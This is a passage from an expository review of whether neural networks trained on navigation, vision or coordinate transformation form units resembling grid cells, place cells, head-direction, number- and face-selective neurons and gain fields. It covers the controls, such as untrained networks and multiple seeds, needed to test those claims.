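*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* shows how to carry out several of these steps. Its networks responded to stimuli in two contexts, and the researchers sorted the hidden units by whether they responded in one context or both.

- State the criterion before looking at the units. In that work, a unit counted as task-selective if it responded in one context and gave exactly zero for every stimulus in the other. For a gain field, the criterion could be a receptive-field peak that stays in place and a remainder larger than noise would produce.
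- Run the same test on the same network with random weights. The researchers measured selectivity before training to make sure that the starting weights had not already divided the units into groups.
- Train several networks from different random seeds and report how much they differ. Units in one network share a training history, so a thousand of them are not a thousand independent observations.
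- Report the share of all units that pass, and include silent ones in the total. If 20 of 100 units pass and 60 never respond, the share is 20%, not 50%.
- Intervene on the property in question, with a prediction made beforehand and a matched control group of units.

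## Do networks trained on navigation form grid cells and place cells?

The 1988 network added two positions once per trial, but an animal finding its way in the dark has to keep adding its movements to its estimate of where it is. If it walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north, it can work out from its movements alone that it is 5 metres from its starting point. Neuroscientists call this path integration. Each new estimate includes the errors of earlier steps, so the errors accumulate until the animal meets a wall or a landmark.

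Two connected brain regions help mammals keep track of where they are. Place cells in the hippocampus usually fire at one location, though some fire at several unrelated ones. Grid cells in the medial entorhinal cortex fire at many locations that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Head-direction cells respond to the direction the head is facing, and border cells respond to a wall at the edge of the space. Researchers have reported units like all four types in networks trained on navigation, but they disagree sharply about the grid cells.

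A single grid cell's firing cannot identify a location, because the cell fires in many places. Grid cells come in modules, groups that share one spacing and orientation, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next. If one cell fires every 30 cm along a straight track and another fires every 42 cm, and both fire at the start, they next fire together at 210 cm. A few modules together can therefore identify locations without ambiguity across a large space, which a network whose units all have the same spacing cannot do.

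### The grid score

To decide whether a firing map counts as a grid, researchers compare it with copies of itself shifted by every possible distance and direction. They plot the correlation for each shift. For a triangular lattice, this plot (the autocorrelogram) has a central peak with six others around it. The researchers remove the central peak, which every map has, then rotate the plot and correlate it with the unrotated version. A triangular lattice looks the same after a turn of 60° or 120°, but not after 30°, 90° or 150°. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, give the usual formula, in which ρ is the correlation after each turn:

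grid score = min(ρ₆₀, ρ₁₂₀) − max(ρ₃₀, ρ₉₀, ρ₁₅₀)

With invented correlations, three kinds of map would score as follows.

| Firing map | ρ₃₀ and ρ₁₅₀ | ρ₆₀ and ρ₁₂₀ | ρ₉₀ | Grid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular lattice | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Square lattice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Parallel stripes | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |

The score measures symmetry, so a map with the right symmetry but no repeating pattern can score highly. The modellers discussed here also set different thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.8.

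### The first claims

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a network with 100 recurrently connected units. At each of 500 time steps, the network received a simulated animal's speed and direction and had to output the animal's horizontal and vertical coordinates. Neither the inputs nor the target coordinates had a repeating spatial pattern, but some hidden units became active at regularly spaced locations. Others were active along a wall or in parallel bands, and most of the rest had irregular but stable spatial activity patterns.

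The grid-like maps appeared only with a penalty on the units' activity, which Cueva and Wei describe as a metabolic cost. The maps also required random noise in the units and long periods at zero speed, for example 90% of the time, so that the network had to keep its position estimate stable despite the noise.

The networks' grids tended to be rectangular in square arenas and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones. Real grid cells often form triangular lattices even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei suggest that rats raised in a single square room might develop square grids, which an experiment could test. They classified the maps by eye and don't report grid scores or the number of grid-like units. The usual grid score would exclude square lattices, so their "grid-like" category is broader than the one in later papers.

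Andrea Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in the same year, in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. Their network also received velocities, but they trained it to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each with a Gaussian bump of activity around its own location. During training they used dropout, which silences randomly chosen units at each step.

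Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, replaced these bumps with a target in which each simulated place cell still responded most at its own location, but a ring of inhibition surrounded the peak. They argued that the hexagonal patterns in Banino's network were indistinguishable from smoothed random noise, and that their own target would produce real lattices if the hidden units could not have negative activity. A fuller account, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, reports that networks trained this way formed hexagonal grid cells and fit neural recordings better than hand-designed models did.

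### How the target can produce a lattice

Sorscher's theory explains why a ring of inhibition would matter. It approximates the way training changes a unit's firing map r by

dr/dt = −λr + Σr

The constant λ comes from the penalty on large weights, and Σ describes how similar the targets' activity is at every pair of locations. Any map is a sum of waves of different lengths. Under this equation, each wave grows in proportion to its strength in Σ, so the strongest wave eventually dominates. If that wave is flat, the map has no repeating pattern.

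A one-dimensional calculation shows how sensitive the outcome is. The central bump has a height and width of 1, and any bump subtracted from it is twice as wide.

| Target | Strength of the flat pattern | Strength of a repeating wave |
|---|---|---|
| Central bump alone | 1 | 0.40 (length 6.5) |
| Minus a wide bump of half the height | 0 | 0.22 (length 6.5) |
| Minus a wide bump of equal height | 1 | 0.14 (length 5.3) |

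Only the second target favours a repeating wave, because its two bumps have equal areas and cancel exactly in the flat pattern. On a two-dimensional floor, waves of the favoured wavelength can run in any direction. If activity cannot be negative, the theory predicts a combination of three waves at 60° to one another, whose crests cross in a triangular lattice. The spacing of the lattice depends on the width of the target's bumps, which the modeller chooses.

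### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how often networks trained to path integrate form grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the recurrent architecture, activation function, training method, random seed and form of the target. A network passed the navigation test if its position error was below 10 cm. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit exceeded the threshold (0.8 in the comparison across targets).

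Most of the networks learned to path integrate, but few had even one grid cell. The targets that produced grid cells were differences of softmaxes, which are normalised and have an inhibitory ring. Coordinates and plain Gaussian bumps did not produce them.

The overall share of networks with grid cells depends on how many unsuitable settings the modellers include in the sweep, so it is less informative than it looks. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before, though, which should have raised the share. Their stronger evidence comes from experiments in which they changed one feature of a network known to form grids.

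One of these concerned a mismatch between papers and code. Sorscher's group had described its target as the difference of two Gaussians of equal height, but the code used the normalised version. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as described, no grids formed. In the one-dimensional calculation, equal heights bring back the flat pattern, which may explain why. Schaeffer and colleagues then searched densely among other relative heights that the theory allowed. Only 1 run in 1,086 surpassed the grid scores that the normalised target gave, and two runs with the same settings as that run but different random seeds scored poorly. Surpassing those scores is a demanding test, but they also report that most networks trained on such targets did no better than smoothed random noise.

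Real place cells vary in size and often fire in several places. In another experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues took the settings that were best for grids and gave the simulated place cells used as targets these same properties. With the more realistic targets, the networks located the animal as accurately as before, but the grid cells disappeared. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that grid cells follow from path integration.

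The networks that formed grid cells almost always formed a single module. Its spacing depended on the width of the bumps in the training targets, so the spacing was not a prediction about the brain.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to explain why such networks had predicted recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. The comparison used regression, which can succeed even if no single unit matches a neuron. They found that architectures whose firing maps varied along more dimensions had higher published scores. More varied maps give a regression more patterns to combine, whether or not any of them are grids, but the researchers caution that a correlation across architectures is not yet strong evidence.

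Their sweep is weaker as a test of Cueva and Wei's network. The settings they list include dropout and a penalty on the size of the weights, but not the added noise and penalty on activity that Cueva and Wei found necessary. The grid score would also have missed rectangular lattices. So the lack of grid cells in networks trained to output coordinates does not show that Cueva and Wei's result fails to replicate under the original conditions.

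### What the two sides still dispute

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the new results were entirely consistent with their theory. They argued that grid cells "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should", and that the theory predicted none in the networks that lacked them.

This answers part of the criticism. Their theory predicts no lattice from a plain Gaussian target, so thousands of failures with such targets would not count against it. Both groups also obtained grids with the normalised target. They still disagree about how reliably the theory's conditions produce grids. Schaeffer's group found no lattices outside the region the theory allows, as predicted, but also none in most networks inside it, so in those results the conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

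The reply's theory also supports the critics' main point, perhaps unintentionally. If the theory is right, the shape of the target determines whether a lattice forms, and a network can path integrate perfectly well with a target whose shape produces no lattice. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) restates the critics' point that networks trained to path integrate almost never develop grid-like tuning unless researchers insert it separately.

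Evidence of place cells with inhibitory surrounds could still justify the ringed target, but Schaeffer and colleagues say that real place cells have no such surrounds. Without that evidence, the theory explains how these trained networks form lattices but gives little reason to think that the brain forms them the same way.

### Grids without place-cell targets

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete suggested that networks might need to meet more requirements to form grid cells. Activity should be non-negative, and the same movement should change the code in the same way everywhere. The code should also represent very many locations, correct its own errors and spread information evenly across cells. These requirements concern the code, so a modeller could impose them without specifying what any place cell does.

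Later self-supervised models took up this idea by training a network on relations between its own states instead of giving it the correct place-cell activity. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Fiete and others trained a network to give nearby positions similar codes. The network formed several modules of grid cells, unlike the earlier path integrators.

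*Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) treats the combined activity of a network's units as a point in a high-dimensional space, which moves as the animal moves. The paper adjusts the velocity input so that a short step moves this point a distance proportional to the step's length, with the same ratio in every direction. This adjustment was crucial for hexagonal patterns in several types of recurrent network, both linear and nonlinear.

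These models are not open to the criticism that the modeller built grid cells into the training target through place cells. But the modeller still imposes a geometric rule, which raises the question of why the brain would follow it. One possible answer is that nearby places look, smell and feel similar, so a network that predicts sensory input might learn the rule without having it imposed.

### Grid-like and place-like units in one network

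Wang and colleagues tested this possibility in their 2026 network. It received the animal's speed, the angle of its last turn, and 1,024 artificial sensory signals that varied smoothly across an arena 2.2 metres square. By default, a random 20% of these signals were masked. The network had to predict the complete set of signals at the next step. This target contained no coordinates or place cells.

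Wang and colleagues first connected a network that forms place-like units to a second network that received movement signals, but the second formed stripes and irregular fields. Their successful version was a single network of 2,048 units, only half of which received outside input. It followed Dale's law, a rule from neurobiology that a neuron's outgoing connections are either all excitatory or all inhibitory. They made 80% of the units excitatory and fixed every bias at zero.

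A unit counted as place-like if it had fewer than three firing fields, with at least 35% of its activity in the largest. It counted as grid-like if it had at least four fields and a grid score above 0.3. Over ten random seeds, the networks had 30.0 ± 19.2 grid-like units (mean ± standard deviation), about 1.5% of all units, and 299.4 ± 4.9 place-like units, about 15%. The number of grid-like units varied much more between seeds than the number of place-like units.

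The number of units that count as grid cells depends heavily on the threshold. In the network that Wang and colleagues analyse most closely, 58 units scored above 0.3 and 542 above 0.1. Some of the additional units had triangular patterns that were distorted near the walls. Wang and colleagues also trained 1,000 networks with different levels of noise, masking and decay of activity, and report that grid cells and place cells coexist across these settings. They used the 0.1 threshold for this comparison, so it shows that roughly periodic maps are common but doesn't establish that clear lattices are.

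Several changes removed or reduced the grid-like units:

| Change to the network | Grid-like units | Place-like units |
|---|---|---|
| Training also adjusts the biases | None | Still form |
| Much more of the sensory input is masked | Fail to form | Form, and spread to units without direct input |
| Less noise in the units | Less common | Form at nearly all settings |
| No Dale's law | Fall from 58 to 3 | No count given |
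| No movement input | Still form | Still form |

Wang and colleagues attribute the first result to inhibition. A negative bias can keep a unit's activity low on its own, so the network no longer needs the inhibitory feedback from other units that seems to support the grids. The result without movement input is more surprising, since grid cells are thought to support path integration. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network can infer movement from changes in its sensory input.

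The comparison without Dale's law is less secure than the fall from 58 grid-like units to 3 suggests, because the intact network's 58 was well above the ten-seed average of 30. A count of 3 is only about 1.4 standard deviations below that average, and even zero is only about 1.6 below. Wang and colleagues give one count for each altered network. Training ten seeds of each would show whether the changes remove the grids or whether some of the low counts reflect chance variation between seeds. The maps of the remaining units, which were striped or irregular, do support their interpretation.

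They also compared the network with recordings from rats in a hairpin maze, a series of parallel corridors connected at alternate ends. As in the rats, grid patterns broke up between corridors and gradually recovered in the open arena. The network kept learning for 100,000 updates in each setting, so further training contributed to these changes along with the new layout. The network's place-like units kept their locations, which is a prediction about rats because the original experiment did not report place cells.

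The network formed only one module, with an average spacing of 25.6 cm. In the earlier path integrators, spacing depended on the width of the target bumps. Here it might depend on the smoothness of the sensory signals, which the modellers also chose. Varying that smoothness in the same arena would help show how much the lattice reflects the task.

### Compass units and shifters

Tracking head direction is an easier problem, because direction is a single variable that repeats every 360°. In *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave a network of 100 units the animal's initial direction and then its turning speed at each step, and trained it to output the sine and cosine of the current direction. Training penalised high activity, and activity could not be negative.

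Two main classes of unit formed, compass units and shifters. Each compass unit responded most when the animal faced a particular direction and was largely unaffected by turning speed. Shifters also had preferred directions, but some responded more during clockwise turns and others during counterclockwise turns. In both classes, the preferred directions covered the full circle. The target contained none of this tuning, because a sine or cosine changes gradually around the circle and has no narrow bump at each direction.

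The shifters combine two variables because the network has to move a bump of activity from one set of compass units to the next. Suppose the animal faces north and turns clockwise. A signal for turning alone would excite all the compass units equally, while a signal for direction alone would not indicate when to move the bump. A shifter that responds strongly only when the animal faces north and turns clockwise excites compass units with preferred directions slightly clockwise of its own and inhibits those on the other side.

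This resembles a gain field, with turning speed in place of eye position. The match is imperfect because the peak of a shifter's tuning curve moves somewhat as turning speed changes, whereas the peaks in area 7a stayed in place. Cueva and colleagues show neurons in rats whose peaks and response sizes both change with turning speed.

They tested the units' roles by cutting connections. When they cut the clockwise shifters' connections while the animal was still, the bump drifted counterclockwise, which suggests that the two groups normally push against each other. When they cut both groups' connections, the bump stayed in place. When they cut the compass units' connections, the bump broke up into diffuse activity, and a bump formed again once they restored the connections.

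The wiring also resembled that of the fruit fly, in which shifter neurons connect to compass neurons with a similar sideways offset. However, each shifter in the network affects several compass units, whereas each one in the fly connects to a single compass neuron. This is still stronger evidence than the grid-cell studies provide, because the tuning, connections and effects of damage all fit one explanation of how the network works. Cueva and colleagues excluded units with almost no activity, so their statement that most units match the biological system does not cover those units.

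### Place fields from memory

Place-like units also form without a spatial target. In *Time Makes Space*, Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network to reconstruct a simulated animal's complete sensory experiences from noisy, partly masked versions as the animal explored a room. As in the 2026 model, each sensory signal varied smoothly with location but was only weakly tied to any one place. A penalty kept the network's total activity low.

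The measure of spatial tuning was how much information a unit's firing gives about location. A unit that fires evenly in 1/32 of the room and nowhere else scores log₂ 32, or 5 bits. The sensory inputs scored about 0.29 bits. In a typical network, about 10% of the hidden units were active, and about 80% of those scored above 5 bits, so roughly 8% of all hidden units had strong spatial tuning. Units in untrained networks can also have place-like fields, so a comparison with random weights is essential here.

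Wang and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The possible sensory experiences in a room form a curved surface on which neighbouring locations lie close together. A hidden unit is active on one side of a flat boundary. If the boundary cuts off a small bulge in the surface, the unit responds only in the corresponding patch of the room. Units that respond almost everywhere are less useful for telling locations apart, so training tends to rotate their boundaries or reduce their influence on the output.

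The network also reproduced remapping, in which place cells change their firing when an animal enters a different room. When the simulated animal moved to a second room, 39 of the selected units stopped responding, 94 began to respond and 130 were active in both rooms. Many fired at their original locations again when the animal went back to the first room. The connections between hidden units had changed much more than those from the inputs, so Wang and colleagues predict that blocking recurrent connections in the hippocampus would leave place fields intact but prevent the old map from returning.

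### From the animal's view to a map of the room

An animal sees a wall to its left or right, but a place cell responds to a location in the room. To link the two, the brain has to add the direction the head is facing to the wall's direction relative to the head. The 1988 network did the same kind of addition with retinal position and eye position.

*A model of egocentric to allocentric understanding in mammalian brains* describes a network that learned to convert egocentric information into allocentric information by predicting what the animal would see next. Some of its units resembled head-direction cells and place cells. Others responded to boundaries in a fixed direction, relative to either the room or the animal. As in Wang and colleagues' networks, the modellers did not include these responses in the training target.

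In *A neural-level model of spatial memory and imagery*, Bicanski and Burgess connect the conversion to gain fields. Their model links animal-centred representations in the parietal cortex with viewpoint-independent ones in and around the hippocampus, through the retrosplenial cortex. It includes gain-field neurons alongside place, grid and head-direction cells. To look for gain-field units in the prediction network, one could vary the wall's direction and the animal's heading independently and measure whether heading scales a unit's response to the wall.

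## Do untrained networks contain neuron-like units too?

Before training, a network already has all its layers and connections, but its weights are random. Its units still respond to input, and researchers have reported units in untrained networks that respond selectively to faces, locations in a room and numbers of dots. If a network may contain such units before training, finding them afterwards is weak evidence that training produced them.

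### How chance produces a preference

A unit that receives many signals from an image through random weights will almost certainly have a different average response to faces than to other objects, because the two averages would be equal only if the weights happened to balance. So nearly every unit has some preference, but a face-selective unit needs one that is large compared with how much its responses vary within each group of images.

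A selectivity index expresses this as the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. A moderate change in how distinct the faces are can greatly change the number of selective units, here those with an index above 1. Suppose the index in a random layer of 43,264 units follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25. Only about one unit will have an index above 1. If faces differ more consistently from the other objects, so that the standard deviation is 0.5, about 980 units will.

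### Units that prefer a number

Some neurons in monkeys, crows and humans respond most to a particular number of items. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder looked for similar units in a convolutional network in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (2019). They had trained the network to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 classes. They removed its classifying layers and showed the rest of the network 336 images, each containing between 1 and 30 items. The images were divided into three sets, each with seven images for each of 16 numbers. Two sets controlled for properties such as total area, density and overall outline.

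A unit counted as number-selective if its response depended significantly on the number of items (P < 0.01) but not on the stimulus set. Of 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) met this criterion, close to the share of number-selective neurons reported in animals with no number training. The units' tuning curves were wider for larger numbers, as they are in neurons. A small network trained on these units' responses judged whether two new images contained the same number of items with 81% accuracy (chance was 50%). Nasr and colleagues concluded that number selectivity can be a by-product of exposure to natural images, but they compared the units only with neurons, not with the same network before training.

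In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu call the claim "unfortunately incorrect" because the sample of images was too small. According to the paper's meta-review at NeurIPS 2020, a machine-learning conference, they found that the same network with random weights also had many number-selective units. With larger samples of images, the test detected none.

False positives probably explain only a small part of this. If the units' responses had nothing to do with number, about 1% of them, or 376, would still pass the test for an effect of number. A likelier cause is the requirement that the set have no significant effect. With only seven images for each combination, a test can easily miss a weak effect of the items' size or spacing, so a unit with such an effect can pass. More images would reveal the effect and disqualify the unit. If this is right, many of the units respond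 to number but also to size or spacing.

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Number Sense in Untrained Deep Neural Networks*, also found number-selective units without training, but considered them genuine. They report that the units' responses are enough to tell numbers apart independently of simple visual cues. They trace the tuning to combinations of units whose activity steadily rises or falls with number. An invented example shows how this can work:

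| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Falling unit | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Rising + falling | 8 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| 3 × rising + falling | 10 | 19 | 24 | 25 | 22 |

The sum of the two units peaks at three dots, although neither unit does on its own, because both curves level off. Tripling the weight of the rising unit moves the peak to four dots. Random weights mix such units in many different proportions, so units in the next layer will respond most strongly to different numbers of dots.

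Nasr and colleagues had rejected this explanation for their trained network. They found that only 0.5% of the units in its final layer had responses that rose or fell steadily with number, and silencing those units did not eliminate the tuned ones. However, they searched only among units that had already passed the number-selectivity test. A unit whose response rose with number but also depended on dot size would have failed that test and so would not have been silenced. The mechanism may therefore have operated in their network too.

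The follow-up paper *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* cites the results from both trained and untrained networks and attributes the number sense to mechanisms inherent in the visual system. Training may matter more for realistic pictures. In *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks*, a trained AlexNet coded number differently from an untrained one. The paper suggests that training helps the network separate objects from their background, which is easy for dots on a plain display.

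### Units that prefer faces

The evidence for untrained face units is stronger. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet's convolutional layers random weights and showed the network 200 images from each of six categories: faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They controlled the images for brightness, contrast, size and position, and counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each other category (P < 0.001).

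Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth layer (about 0.6%) passed as face units. Only 0.008% passed in the first layer, so the selectivity seems to need several rounds of summing and thresholding. A unit that responded alike to all six categories would pass a given one of the five comparisons only 0.05% of the time, so chance would produce at most about 22 face units in the fifth layer, far fewer than 250.

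The face units also responded more to faces than to other objects in four new sets of stimuli, including faces from other collections and computer-generated ones. They did not respond more to scrambled faces, which keep the local parts, than to other objects. They responded less to inverted faces than to upright ones.

Baek and colleagues also found units that preferred objects other than faces. Among the units they analysed most closely, 465 preferred faces, 772 horns, 107 flowers, 63 chairs and 7 hands. When they tested 1,000 classes of photographs, they found selective units for 39. A class tended to have more selective units if the fifth layer's responses to its images clustered more tightly (r = 0.59). This is to be expected from the calculation with the selectivity index, because tight clusters make the spread within a group small compared with the difference between groups.

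They also varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of the usual value, which had little effect on the number of face units. This is unsurprising, because a unit in AlexNet outputs zero if its summed input is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Doubling the weights therefore multiplies the responses by roughly the same factor for every image, which leaves the index almost unchanged. The size of the weights matters much more in a network of sigmoid units, such as the 1988 one.

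The evidence that untrained networks generalise across viewing angles is weaker. Baek and colleagues report units that respond to faces equally from any angle, but they counted a unit as such if its responses to five views, with ten faces per view, did not differ significantly. Like the number test, this criterion favours units whose responses differ by too little for such a small sample to detect. *Challenging the Classical View* describes a more demanding test of a different untrained network. The experimenters trained a read-out layer on two views of the faces and tested it on a third. The layer identified facial expressions with about 16% accuracy, close to chance, and people with at most 14%. Random features may be enough to distinguish faces from objects such as flowers, but not to recognise a person from a new angle.

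Baek and colleagues then trained AlexNet on three versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Training images | Face units compared | Average selectivity, relative to untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 4,267 | – |
| Photographs without recognisable faces | 2,452 | Lower |
| Ordinary ImageNet, with some faces but no face class | 3,561 | Lower |
| ImageNet with an added face class | 3,585 | Higher |

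Training reduced the number of face units in every case. But the network trained with an added face class detected faces better than the untrained network, while the one trained without faces detected them worse. Baek and colleagues suggest that training with faces sharpened the strongly tuned units and eliminated the weakly tuned ones. Part of the improvement may come from familiarity, because the faces they added to the training images came from their own study.

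The face units are also probably not necessary for detecting faces. A classifier that used only the 465 face units did nearly as well as one that used the whole layer, but so did a classifier that used only units selective for other categories. The images came from six categories, so a unit that prefers horns also helps to distinguish faces from horns.

### Place cells in networks that never navigate

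Luo, Mok and Love, in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, use object-recognition networks to make a more radical argument. In a virtual laboratory, they simulated an animal that looked in 24 directions from each of 289 points in a square arena. They fed each view separately into a vision network, with no information about movement or the order of the views. They tested two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which has a different architecture, using versions trained on photographs and versions with random weights.

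Linear decoders trained on the views from 30% of the points could estimate the animal's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall at the other points. Even with untrained networks, the decoders did much better than guessing. Luo and colleagues also applied published criteria for place, head-direction and border cells to every unit. Many units passed, and a large share were tuned to both place and direction. Untrained networks also contained such units.

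To test whether these units mattered, Luo and colleagues ranked them by how strongly they showed the expected tuning, removed the top-ranked ones and trained new decoders on the rest. The errors hardly grew, even with a large share of the units removed, and removing the same number at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoders increased the errors more, but the remaining units still carried some spatial information.

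The paper concludes that spatial cell types are inevitable in complex networks and superfluous for spatial cognition. The removal experiment shows only that spatial information was widely spread, because each decoder was new and could learn to use whatever information remained. It doesn't show that a network which already relied on the place-like units could lose them without harm. In comments eLife published with the paper, one reviewer similarly objected that the network should perform a navigation task before anyone lesions its tuned units.

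Whether such units are "inevitable" depends on how strict the criteria are. Luo and colleagues accepted place fields that covered up to half the arena. A unit that fires evenly in half of a room and nowhere else carries 1 bit of information about location. Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues required 5 bits in their memory-based model of place fields, so untrained units that meet the looser criterion might not meet the stricter one. Luo and colleagues' analysis also left out grid cells, as another reviewer noted. Grid cells fire in a triangular lattice, which would be a harder pattern to get by accident.

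The reviewers also cited evidence that real spatial cells respond to more than the current view. Some keep their spatial tuning in darkness, when a vision network would have nothing to respond to. If a prominent landmark moves, head-direction cells shift their preferred directions together, including cells that prefer directions facing away from it. Independent visual units would not be expected to shift together in this way.

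Luo and colleagues replied that they were offering a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain, and that researchers should test claims about new cell types against such hypotheses. They also planned to blur the images to match a rodent's vision and to vary the room. Their demand for a null hypothesis is reasonable, but it also applies to their own conclusion. They could dismiss place cells as a by-product only if they showed that real place cells are no better tuned than the units in the vision network, and they did not make that comparison.

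### What random weights supply in the 1988 network

Nobody seems to have published a direct test for gain fields in a randomly weighted network that receives retinal and eye-position signals. Neither of the two closest results is such a test. Zipser showed the receptive fields of untrained units, but not how their responses changed with eye position. The later model without learning did have gain fields, but its modellers had chosen each neuron's preferred retinal location and eye position.

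To estimate what a test might find, suppose a sigmoid unit has a bias of 0, a stimulus adds 0.2 to its input, and eye position adds −0.1, 0 or 0.1. Small starting weights would produce weak inputs like these. The last two columns show the same unit with inputs ten times stronger.

| Eye position | Total activity, weak inputs | Evoked response, weak inputs | Total activity, strong inputs | Evoked response, strong inputs |
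|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.525 | 0.050 | 0.731 | 0.462 |
| Centre | 0.550 | 0.050 | 0.881 | 0.381 |
| Right | 0.574 | 0.049 | 0.953 | 0.222 |

With weak inputs, the total activity rises in almost equal steps, so it would count as a planar gain field, but the evoked response barely changes. With strong inputs, the evoked response falls by half, and the total activity no longer follows a straight line.

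Nearly every unit in an untrained network with small weights could therefore have a planar gain field, if one measures total activity. The slopes would be shallow, but no noise would hide them. Every trained unit in Zipser's comparison had a planar gain field by that measure, but this is then weaker evidence that training had an effect. The evoked response is a better measure for detecting one.

A network with entirely random weights would not give an accurate output, because at least the output weights have to match the task. Whether the hidden weights also need training depends on the number of hidden units. Pouget and Sejnowski changed only the output weights, but they had arranged 121 hidden units to cover all the combinations. A large enough random layer might also contain suitable combinations. Baek and colleagues point to a similar idea in the theory of reservoir computing, where only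 the read-out of a random recurrent network is trained. Nine random units, the number in the 1988 network, would probably not be enough for the Gaussian output code. One could test this by freezing the hidden weights at their starting values, training only the output weights and measuring how many hidden units the network needs.

Training also smoothed the receptive fields in Zipser's network. Smooth receptive fields and accurate output from only a few units are therefore more likely to result from training than gain modulation is.

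### Subtracting the untrained network

We can tell whether training produced neuron-like units only by comparing the trained network with the same network before training. If 90% of units have gain fields after training and 85% had them before, training accounts for at most a small part of the 90%. *Challenging the Classical View* makes this kind of comparison for face recognition, subtracting the untrained network's accuracy from the trained network's. The choice of measure matters, because in Baek's networks training with an added face class left fewer face units but made them more selective.

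A second control would be useful for gain fields, because training can strengthen them simply by enlarging the weights. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, made their "untrained" network by shuffling the weights of a trained AlexNet within each layer. The network was not strictly untrained, because shuffling changes the arrangement of the weights but keeps the values that training produced. In the 1988 network, one could shuffle the retinal weights and the eye-position weights separately. If the gain fields stayed as strong, their strength would come from the size of the weights. If they weakened, the arrangement would matter too, and training the same network on a different task could show whether that arrangement depends on learning to locate objects.

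## Does the resemblance show that the brain computes the same way?

Even if comparisons with untrained networks showed that strong, well-arranged gain fields appear only in networks trained to locate objects, Andersen and Zipser's suggestion that the parietal cortex uses the same algorithm would still rest on three assumptions: that the cortex works on the same problem, uses gain fields to solve it, and goes through the same steps. Physiologists have learned a good deal about the first two since 1988, mostly from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which is next to area 7a.

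### The missing output neurons

Andersen and Zipser found no neurons in area 7a like the network's head-centred output units, but they thought such neurons might be in another area. Later findings help their case. In the 1990s other groups reported neurons with head-centred receptive fields in the parieto-occipital sulcus, the premotor cortex and the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), as Yang and colleagues recount.

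Finding neurons that resemble the output layer doesn't show that they get their tuning from neurons with gain fields. The receptive fields in VIP also form a continuum. Some move with the eyes, some stay fixed relative to the head, and many fall in between, whereas the 1988 network had a sharp division between its hidden and output layers.

It is also unclear whether the brain ultimately computes head-centred location. The modellers chose that as the target, but the brain may compute several kinds of location at once. Uchimura, Kumano and Kitazawa (2024), in *Neural Transformation from Retinotopic to Background-Centric Coordinates in the Macaque Precuneus*, studied a parietal region on the inner surface of the brain where neurons represent location relative to the visual background.

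### Receptive fields that move part of the way

In their 2023 study, Yang and colleagues mapped receptive fields in LIP and the frontal eye fields while monkeys looked at one point and then at another, usually 15° away. They flashed small white squares on a grid of positions 6° apart. For each neuron, they divided the distance the receptive field's centre had moved by the distance the eyes had moved. The result is 1 for a perfectly retinotopic neuron and 0 for a perfectly head-centred one.

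The average was 0.68 for 280 neurons in LIP and 0.65 for 242 in the frontal eye fields. So the average receptive field in LIP moved about 10° after a 15° eye movement. When Yang and colleagues used only the most responsive part of each field, the averages rose to about 0.74, still significantly below 1. Most neurons were close to retinotopic and only a few were fully head-centred.

A hidden unit in the 1988 network could not behave like the intermediate neurons, because its wiring fixes the peak of its receptive field at one place on the retina. The centre of a lopsided field might move slightly as the unit approached its maximum output, but that seems unlikely to explain a shift of a quarter to a third. To produce such shifts, a network needs an additional feature, like the second layer in Blohm's reaching model.

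A 2005 model by Avillac, Denève and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues describe, uses feedback instead. Its head-centred output units send signals back to the hidden units, and the strength of this feedback determines how far the hidden receptive fields shift. This fits the recordings, but the model can produce any intermediate shift, so the fit is only weak evidence for it. Yang and colleagues also question why the brain would send feedback that makes LIP slightly head-centred if gain fields in LIP already allow VIP to form fully head-centred receptive fields.

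They conclude that LIP and the frontal eye fields must use gain fields to convert retinal locations into head-centred ones, because so few neurons in these areas are head-centred. This argument by elimination works only if these areas do the conversion at all, and mapping receptive fields at two eye positions cannot establish that.

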